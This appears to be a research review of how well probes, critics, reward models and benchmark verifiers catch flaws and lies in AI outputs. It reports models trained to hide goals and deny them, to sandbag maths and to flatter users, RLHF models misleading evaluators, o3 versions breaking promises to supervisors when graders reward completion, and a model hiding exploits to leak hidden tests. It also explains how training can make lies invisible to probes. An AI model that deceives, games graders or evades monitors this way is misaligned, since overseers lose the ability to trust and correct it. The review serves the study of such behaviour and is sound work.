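All three are inferences, and some are more reliable than others. A model that follows a hint might believe the hint is correct, as a student might trust an answer key.

Evidence in the context is the easiest kind to use at scale, because the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it to build FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. The researchers controlled for transcript length and number of messages so that a probe could not rely on either, as some speech detectors had relied on silence.

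An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This estimate treats the judgments of another AI model, Claude Fable 5, as correct, so it would miss any mistakes that Claude Fable 5 shares with the labelling process. Most of the conversations are also artificial and much simpler than those in real use.

Lies about a hidden goal are a demanding test for probes trained on FIBS. Someone reading the conversations in the training examples could have spotted the falsehoods, but the hidden-goal test lacks that evidence.

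### The hidden-goal experiment

The Bird Labs model has the goal only with enterprise customers. A line in its system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation, gives the customer's tier as "enterprise" or "free". To train the model, the researchers gave one copy of Qwen3.6-27B written instructions to promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers and deny having this goal. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first without those instructions. They also trained the second copy to behave like the original model with free customers.

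The main test compares two different models, so the probe could have responded to some other difference between them. Two further results make this unlikely. When the researchers compared the Bird Labs model's lies with its own honest denials of goals it didn't have, the AUROC was 0.997. When the same model denied the Bird Labs goal to free customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, at a threshold that caught 94% of the lies to enterprise customers. The system prompts for the two tiers differ by one line, so the probe was not just reacting to questions about Bird Labs. The free-tier denials still tended to score higher than the model's other answers (AUROC 0.745), so the probe did not separate the tiers completely.

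The researchers also tested seven models that Cooney and colleagues had trained. For each, they removed the written reasoning and set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 2% of honest denials. They compared the probe with self-report, a simple alternative that measures how likely the model is to answer "No" rather than "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" Even a model that would answer "Yes" may give "No" a higher probability than usual after a lie.

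| What the model hides | Probe's AUROC | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoiding requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering certain users | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assuming the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
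| Assuming the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Answering maths questions badly on purpose | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The Bird Labs result is by far the best of the eight. The median catch rate was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report (the model's own odds), so this task gives little evidence that the probe is better overall. But the two methods did well on different models, so combining them might catch more.

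The probe's elaborate design also made little difference here. The set of six linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe.

If only one denial in a hundred were a lie, about three in four of the probe's flags would be wrong, even if it performed as well as it did in the headline test. The probe also provides no evidence that someone could check to tell the correct flags from the wrong ones.

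The probe did worst on the model that deliberately answers maths questions badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. Its reasoning tends to mention that it was trained to underperform, but seldom that it actually does. When they put a maths question and one of the model's bad answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

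This explanation is possible, but anyone can excuse a probe's miss by saying that the model didn't really believe it was lying. The researchers had kept only denials in which the written reasoning revealed the goal, which is some evidence that the model did know it was lying. The second test was also easier in one respect, because the conversation included a bad answer that would have given someone who knew the mathematics a reason to doubt the denial too.

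### Why an earlier study found that probes failed

In June 2026, four months before *Telling FIBS*, Cooney and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 13 models with secrets, including the seven that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used. They checked that each model's reasoning revealed its secret, and tested whether some of the secrets also affected behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. For instance, a model that believed its user was a woman should use feminine forms when translating the user's words into French.

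The probes had worked fairly well on models that were following instructions to lie, and across 31 models they tended to do better on more capable ones. They did much worse on the models trained to keep secrets. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a standard linear probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that read the model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?" A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this test favoured it because the researchers had selected for secrets that showed in the reasoning.

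The linear probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and it was badly suited to questions about secrets. An influential 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also had a calibration problem. When Cooney and colleagues corrected it, the catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate dropped from at least 96% to 73.2%.

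Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the better of the two earlier probes on the seven shared models. The median AUROC was 0.94 for theirs and 0.75 for the earlier one. The two studies differed in several ways:

- Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on a narrow task, in which a model told the truth or lied about which country a city is in. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the whole of FIBS.
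- The earlier probe read one layer at one token, while the axial probe read six layers and many tokens.
- The studies used different questions and different honest answers for comparison, and the earlier figures also included models built on Qwen3.5-27B.

When Hollinsworth and colleagues used FIBS to train single-layer linear probes, the best layer had a median AUROC of 0.86. This suggests that the larger probe accounts for at least 0.08 or 0.09 of the improvement, but the researchers did not separate the effects of the other changes. The text for this comparison also included the model's written reasoning, unlike the text for the results in the table above. The reasoning revealed the secret, so including it may have helped. On the model that hides its mathematical ability, the new probe still did slightly worse than the old one.

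The later study shows that probes can work in a setting where they had seemed ineffective. But it doesn't meet the standard Cooney and colleagues set for strong safety claims, such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

### Different kinds of deception

A probe that detects one kind of deception may miss others. Natarajan and colleagues tested linear probes on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The standard probe, trained with the honest and deceptive instructions described earlier, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset, in which the model was under pressure to deny facts it could otherwise state correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, which means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

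The researchers then wrote new pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe for general use had a mean AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

That last figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing the results. But the choice was not just luck, since the probe they picked using half of a dataset was also the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In a separate test on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the specialised probe beat the standard one for 12.

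Probes trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate the two classes within each dataset. But a pattern learned in one setting often doesn't carry over to another, and some of the near-perfect probes may have learned quirks of their dataset.

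The standard probe also wrongly flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In another case, the model was instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes, it answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe was reacting to the model departing from what its role called for. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly.

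They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained probes on as many kinds as they could, with some success. In tests on AI agents, their best probes caught more covert harmful actions than language models that read only the visible transcript, and cost much less. They also tested their probes on models developed in China, using 90 politically sensitive questions, and the AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

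The political test was easier than it sounds because the researchers kept only the answers that another AI model had labelled clearly truthful or clearly false. This excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. An answer labelled false was also not necessarily a lie, because the model may have sincerely learned the official account it was repeating.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one made of two language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first model turns a list of activations into an English description, and the second tries to recover the activations from that description. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the recovered activations as close as possible to the originals.

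Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. Unlike a probe's score, a description like this gives an investigator something specific to follow up.

However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. It does not penalize a false detail if the second model can still recover the numbers.

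Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much this matters, using one publicly released version of the tool. The test turned the right description and a wrong one back into activations and checked which came closer to the real activations. The right description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It came closer only 60.2% of the time when the wrong description was the same text with one claim made false. This second result is barely distinguishable from guessing, since it comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

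The false claims were about the content of the conversation, so a person could have caught them by reading it. An investigator would most want to rely on claims about what the model was planning, which nobody can check by reading the conversation. The test was small, and it assumed that the tool's original descriptions were true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an activation oracle, a related tool that answers questions about activations, and asked it whether the model had responded truthfully. With a false alarm rate of at most 2%, it caught 92% of the lies by the model that assumes its user is female, about twice as many as their probe. But it caught only 13% of the lies by the model that flatters certain users, while the probe caught 42%. The oracle also takes far more compute to run than the probe.

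Lindsey, who wrote the December 2026 update for Anthropic's interpretability team, thinks tools that translate activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Trained secrets and unprompted lies

For each of the eight models in the hidden-goal experiment, researchers wrote instructions containing a secret, had a model act on them, and trained another copy to behave the same way without the instructions. Cooney and colleagues warn that models trained this way probably still resemble a model that is following instructions to lie. If a model acquired a hidden goal during ordinary training, without anyone intending it, its internal activity when lying might be quite different.

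The tests are also limited to lies that researchers can prove. Researchers can label a denial as a lie only if they have other evidence of what the model believes, and in both studies they relied heavily on its written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues hid that reasoning from the probe in their main hidden-goal tests, but the model had still written down its goal before answering. Neither study can show how well probes detect a goal that a model never writes down, which is where they would be most useful. These models also hadn't been trained to evade the probes, and the next section covers the problems such training could cause.

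The Bird Labs model also shows that a probe can judge every answer it sees correctly and still miss that a model lies in other settings. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would have received a denial that was true in that setting, and the probe would have been right not to flag it. To catch the lie, the auditor would have had to pose as an enterprise customer.

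## Using a verifier to select or train a model's outputs

In most of the tests described so far, the verifier's verdicts did not affect the outputs. They do when developers use them to choose which outputs to keep or to reward a model during training. Both uses favor outputs that score well, including some that score well only because the verifier made a mistake. The verifier may therefore catch a much smaller share of the flaws in these outputs than it did in earlier tests.

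### From adversarial networks to reward models

Generative adversarial networks, which date from 2014, rely on this kind of adaptation. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator then adjusts so that the discriminator labels more of its samples real, the discriminator trains on the new samples, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal outcome, the generated samples have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

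This works well when the goal is to resemble existing data. But developers often want something else, such as a correct answer or an original story, and an overseer may not be able to tell from the output alone whether they got it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano named this the informed oversight problem.

Suppose developers reward an AI system for original paintings. A copy of an obscure work could receive as much reward as an original, because the overseer would need to know that painting to catch it. Even an overseer more capable than the system overall could miss the copy. A record of the pictures the system looked at would help, but if the system memorised the painting during training, the evidence is in its learned parameters, where nobody may know how to find it.

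Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model using a reward model's predictions of people's ratings. OpenAI trained CriticGPT this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) groups reward models with discriminators because both are learned substitutes for the real objective.

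### Choosing the best of N outputs

The simplest way to use a verifier is to generate N outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how much this gains in an idealised case. Let P be the verifier's score and G the true quality, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

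G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is standard normal noise that is independent of P. The argument has three steps:

1. The chosen output has the highest of N scores, so its average score is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables.
2. The choice depends only on the scores, which carry no information about Z. The average of Z for the chosen output is therefore still zero.
3. The average true quality of the chosen output is ρ times the expected maximum.

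For N = 100, the expected maximum is about 2.5, so the gain is about 2.5ρ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 1.25, about as much as a perfect verifier would gain by choosing among six outputs. The gain grows slowly with N. At N = 1,000, the expected maximum is 3.2 and the gain with the same verifier is 1.6.

Even in this case the score is misleading, because the chosen output scores 2.5 standard deviations above average but its quality is only 1.25 standard deviations above average. However, more selection never does harm.

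### Why quality can fall while the score rises

In that calculation, the verifier's errors are random noise. Real verifiers also make systematic errors, and choosing the output with the highest score favours outputs whose scores have been raised by any error.

For example, suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it the top score, although its true quality is three standard deviations below average. For all other outputs, the verifier's correlation with quality is 0.8. The average gain is then

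(chance of no trick) × 0.8 × (expected maximum) − (chance of a trick) × 3.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the chosen one uses the trick | Average gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.9 |

When choosing from 1,000 outputs, the verifier does worse than picking one at random. Yet a test on 500 random outputs would probably include no examples of the trick, so the verifier would look excellent.

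Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed

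d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model usually produces. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000.

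Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model did not reach its peak any sooner. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues used a model as the gold standard in their experiment, but Reddy and Karmakar got their ground truth by running programs. They trained a small language model to write Python and rewarded it using a simple learned verifier that scored the code without running it. Over 400 training steps, the score the verifier gave rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The programs' average score on real tests peaked at 0.617 but fell to 0.063 by the end, when the model was writing useless fragments of about 17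 tokens.

Some of that drop may have had other causes, since the score of a model rewarded with the real tests also fell, from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460. But the gap between 0.063 and 0.460 is large enough to attribute mainly to the verifier. These figures come from one run per reward, and the verifier was deliberately weak.

Other recent studies found the same pattern with language models as graders or in specialised fields. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) based the reward on a checklist of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points while its training reward rose. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

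Training the verifier on more data raises the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

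Selecting outputs with a flawed verifier does not always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that overrates every output by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks the outputs correctly. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's synthetic tests, a weak verifier's choices stopped improving as N rose to 4,096 but did not get worse, while a stronger verifier's choices kept improving.

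Correlation with true quality is also an unreliable guide to how well a verifier selects outputs. The weak verifier in that test had a correlation of about 0.5, but at N = 4,096 its choices achieved 32% of the quality that perfect selection would have. A language model judging real code had a correlation of 0.12 and achieved 74% at N = 32. Selection depends on how well a verifier ranks the outputs near the top, which a correlation across all outputs may not reflect.

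### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become easier to fool when a model trains on a reward based on their approval. They compared people's judgments of outputs from models before and after RLHF, on two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
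- **Programming.** Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run it.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who tended to write only a few simple tests.

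RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for reading in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

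The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about experts with plenty of time, and are more relevant to the hurried raters who often supply training data.

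Wen and colleagues also tried an activation probe. It detected bad code with an AUROC of 0.993 in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, possibly because those models did not internally represent their answers as wrong and so gave a deception probe nothing to detect.

### Models that side with their grader

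A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader:

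1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far the style followed the grader's supposed preference.

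The documents described what each party wanted, but not how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate an example. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it did poorly on the model trained to please users.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

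Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. These were the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when told that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that training had improved its honesty.

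Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap on a second task, which involved falsifying reports. They considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, but concluded that none accounted for the results. The versions tested were unreleased and had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used.

Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it shift further towards the grader's preferred style. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

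A more accurate verifier might not prevent this, because siding with the grader earns just as much reward when the grader is right. The difference would matter mainly when the model predicts that the grader will be wrong or absent.

### Training the verifier along with the model

Developers can keep training the verifier while the outputs change, as in generative adversarial networks. In prover-verifier training, which Kirchner and colleagues tested in 2024, a weaker model learns to judge solutions to mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover is trained to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that it accepts. The verifier is then trained on solutions from both, so its training data keeps gaining new attempts to fool it.

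Reddy and Karmakar highlight the main result, that people also found the resulting reasoning easier to check. Wen and colleagues found the opposite. A plausible reason is that the helpful prover earned its reward only for correct solutions, while Wen and colleagues' models could earn theirs for wrong ones. The method therefore needs problems with known answers, at least during training. It also produces a sneaky prover whose wrong solutions become harder for people to catch.

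DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a second verifier to check the first. The first reads a written proof, lists its errors and gives it a score. If training rewarded only the score, this verifier could be rewarded for correctly giving a flawed proof a low score even if it invented the error it reported. The second verifier checks whether the reported errors exist, and its verdict affects the first one's reward. The first verifier then supplies the reward for a model that writes proofs.

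The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, but we can't tell from that score how much the second verifier contributed, because it depends on the whole system. Nie and colleagues' tests, described earlier, are better evidence for the idea. In those tests, validating each reported error separately raised the catch rate at the same false alarm rate.

### Which verifiers stand up to optimisation

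A verifier is sound, in the sense used here, if the outputs it accepts really have the property in question. The main kinds compare roughly as follows:

| Verifier | Soundness | Cost | Under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Very high for the formal statement | Cheap to run, but someone must formalise the argument | Very robust, apart from wrong statements and kernel faults |
| Execution test | High for the cases tested | Usually cheap once the tests exist | Fairly robust, but models can exploit gaps in the tests |
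| Critic | No guarantee | One or many runs of a language model | Depends on the critic's ability and the difficulty of the task |
| Trained discriminator | No guarantee | Usually very cheap | Often poor if it stays fixed |

The rankings for proof checkers and execution tests largely follow Reddy and Karmakar, who rate human preferences and language-model judges as not robust. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes discriminators as lightweight but narrow, and critics as better suited to complex material.

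When tests are incomplete, training can make incorrect programs that pass them more common, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Aksu (2026) argues in *Maestro Order* that optimisation does not make an execution test accept more wrong answers, because the specification limits what the test can accept. This is too optimistic for incomplete tests. Aksu's results come from a simulation that involved no real models.

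A model may also attack the test system itself. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

A critic's ability seems to matter a good deal. Reddy and Karmakar had two language models choose among programs without running them, and compared their choices with the best available. As the number of programs rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% of the best achievable score to 73%. The stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. Choosing among 32 programs for fairly easy problems is a mild test compared with a long training run.

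The same study found that a judge can make serious mistakes even when nobody tries to deceive it. The researchers told a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the weaker judge, but this mostly failed, partly because the code was usually right. They then looked through 32 ordinary attempts at each problem and picked the one the judge overrated most. The judge overrated these attempts by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

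If developers penalise a model whenever an activation probe flags a lie, the model can improve its reward either by lying less or by changing its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects the lies. The reward is the same either way, but the second change would make the probe useless for monitoring. Keeping the probe out of training avoids this direct pressure, though developers who keep discarding models that it flags are still selecting for ones that it misses.

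### When a trained discriminator can serve as a reward

A discriminator's labels must match the property developers want. A discriminator that separates human proofs from machine-written ones would reward a model for sounding human, even if its proofs were wrong. Nie and colleagues' Putnam test set, described earlier, had this weakness.

Developers also need to test the discriminator on outputs that result from selection or training, especially the highest-scoring ones. Adjusting its scores to be accurate on average is not enough. Reddy and Karmakar point out that an adjustment that keeps the outputs in the same order cannot change which one scores highest.

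A learned verifier can keep up with the model only if someone can supply correct labels for new outputs. In their training experiment, Reddy and Karmakar refitted one copy of the verifier every 25 steps, using labels they got by running a tenth of the latest programs. The model trained against this copy ended with a score of 0.397 on real tests, compared with 0.063 for the model trained against a fixed verifier. Refitting with imperfect labels from a language model also helped, but less, with a final score of 0.288.

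The choice of outputs to label can also matter. In a small synthetic test, the verifier improved more from 150 labels on programs it had selected than from 1,500 labels on random programs. This advantage disappeared on real code, where the verifier had to work across many different problems.

Training must also stop before quality falls too far, and the discriminator's score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising after quality peaks. Aouad and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares the training verifier with a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel is not used in training, so a growing gap between the two scores is a warning sign, unless the panel shares the verifier's errors (see the next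 section).

The size of a verifier's errors on freshly tested programs may not reveal when a model is exploiting the verifier. Reddy and Karmakar had expected that it would, but in their one test it had almost no relationship with the gap between the verifier's score and the real one (a rank correlation of 0.06).

These conditions are easiest to meet for tasks such as programming, where running a sample of outputs provides new labels. They are hardest to meet in cases like the copied painting, because people who cannot tell which paintings are copies cannot correct the discriminator. Further training may then favour copies that are hard to trace.

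## Measuring what a verifier misses

Checking a verifier's flags by hand shows how many flaws it caught. Its catch rate also depends on how many it missed, which people cannot count if they cannot see those flaws. Researchers can estimate the number of missed flaws in several ways, each of which relies on a different assumption.

### Control sets

A control set contains items that researchers know to be sound, usually because of where or when they originated, so any flag on these items is a false alarm.

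*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* checked two text detectors on web pages from before 2022, when machine-written text was rare online. The researchers had set the threshold of one, an open version of Pangram, to flag 1% of the human-written English texts in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates instead of prose.

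A few of the old pages could contain early machine text, but this explains very few of the flags. When the researchers ran the newer commercial Pangram on 20,100 of the pages, it flagged none of the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

A control set cannot measure the catch rate, because a detector that never flagged anything would score perfectly on it. The researchers needed separate collections of machine-written text to estimate that rate, and the results depended heavily on the collection. For English text that a model had written or edited, the open detector's catch rate ranged from 66% to 100%. The detector had also been trained on part of one collection, and excluding that collection lowered its overall catch rate on fully machine-written English from 90% to 73%.

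Control sets work better for detecting machine-written text than for detecting errors. Web pages from 2019 can serve as a control because they contain almost no machine-written text, but there is no year in which published proofs contained almost no mistakes.

### Planted defects

Planting defects provides the known flaws that a control set lacks, and it can clearly expose a blind spot. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, September 2026) tested verifiers for AI agents that configure computer networks. After an agent changes settings, software collects output from the routers into a dossier. A language model then decides whether the dossier shows that the change worked.

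The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. Every copy had one visible defect:

- an outdated snapshot of the network
- output from a command that was not on the approved list
- an observation that a later observation contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw router output

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each dossier three times without knowing which had defects. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

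The researchers had written the checker in advance to catch these four defects, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would catch any others. It does show that a few fixed rules can be far more reliable than a model's judgment once someone has specified the defect. The models also accepted the six sound dossiers, but so would a verifier that accepted everything without reading it. Both models are small, so larger ones might do better, and the test covered only four types of defect.

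An older test had similar results. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model checked data that people had copied from published studies into a table. It passed nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed swapped rows and columns affecting 40 cells in total. It also passed three of four random pieces of text, and for two of them it cited a page of the study as the source. Such citations can mislead readers who don't look up the page.

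A model can report the right number of errors without identifying the right ones. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models that were told how many errors to expect with models that were not. Telling GPT-5.4 the number raised its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for describing the right errors hardly changed (0.201 and 0.202). The study therefore recommends withholding the number. It also makes sense to count a defect as caught only if a flag describes that defect.

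Even a well-run test may use defects unlike natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) altered manuscripts, for example by changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place and leaving the original figure in the results. A verifier can catch this by comparing the two passages, without understanding the research. An author who had measured the speed-up wrongly would probably give the same wrong figure in both places.

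Natural errors may also be harder to find because they have survived their authors' checks. Experimenters can select harder defects to plant, as OpenAI did when training CriticGPT, but nobody can plant a type of error they haven't thought of. A high catch rate on planted defects is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has no blind spots. Failing to catch any of them is still strong evidence of a blind spot.

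### Running counterexamples against the verifier

When a verifier is a program, researchers can look for inputs that it judges wrongly. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) did this for the official verifiers of six benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of tasks for AI agents, and its verifier decides whether an agent has completed a task. Developers often treat these verdicts as ground truth, so a faulty verifier can distort both published scores and training.

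The researchers built attempts whose correctness they knew in advance. A reference solution should pass, and an attempt that does nothing should fail. Dropping one step or changing one value creates a near-miss, which should also fail. Adding a harmless step, such as an extra search, creates an equivalent solution, which should pass. They then ran the real verifier on these attempts.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Defects confirmed by running the verifier |
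|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss, and 24 more cannot tell from the database whether the agent did anything |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
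| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The last two rows understate how common defects are. Some reference solutions did not work in the researchers' set-up, so they could test only 33 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the TB-Science tasks. Of the tasks they could test, about 18% in Terminal-Bench and 8% in TB-Science had a confirmed defect, instead of 9% and 4%.

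An altered solution can still be correct. Terminal-Bench's tests accepted 44 altered solutions, but when the researchers examined them by hand, 34 still met every requirement. Without that check, they would have reported 44 misses instead of 10.

For Agents' Last Exam, an AI agent read about 43,000 lines of the verifiers' code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report, with any doubt counting against the report, and 158 survived. The researchers tested 70 of these by running a counterexample. The verifier behaved as predicted in 36 cases and did not in two. One test failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution had not received full marks.

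One confirmed defect was in a data-processing task. The verifier compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks.

The 36 confirmed reports affect 27 tasks. Since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests supported the report, many of the untested reports are probably right too. Including them would raise the total to 62 of the 82 tasks.

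As a control, the researchers also gave the auditing agent one verifier written to be correct and another with a planted defect. It reported nothing about the first and found the defect in the second. This shows that the agent neither reports defects in every verifier nor misses them all. But two cases are too few to estimate how many defects it misses, so the counts in the table are minimums.

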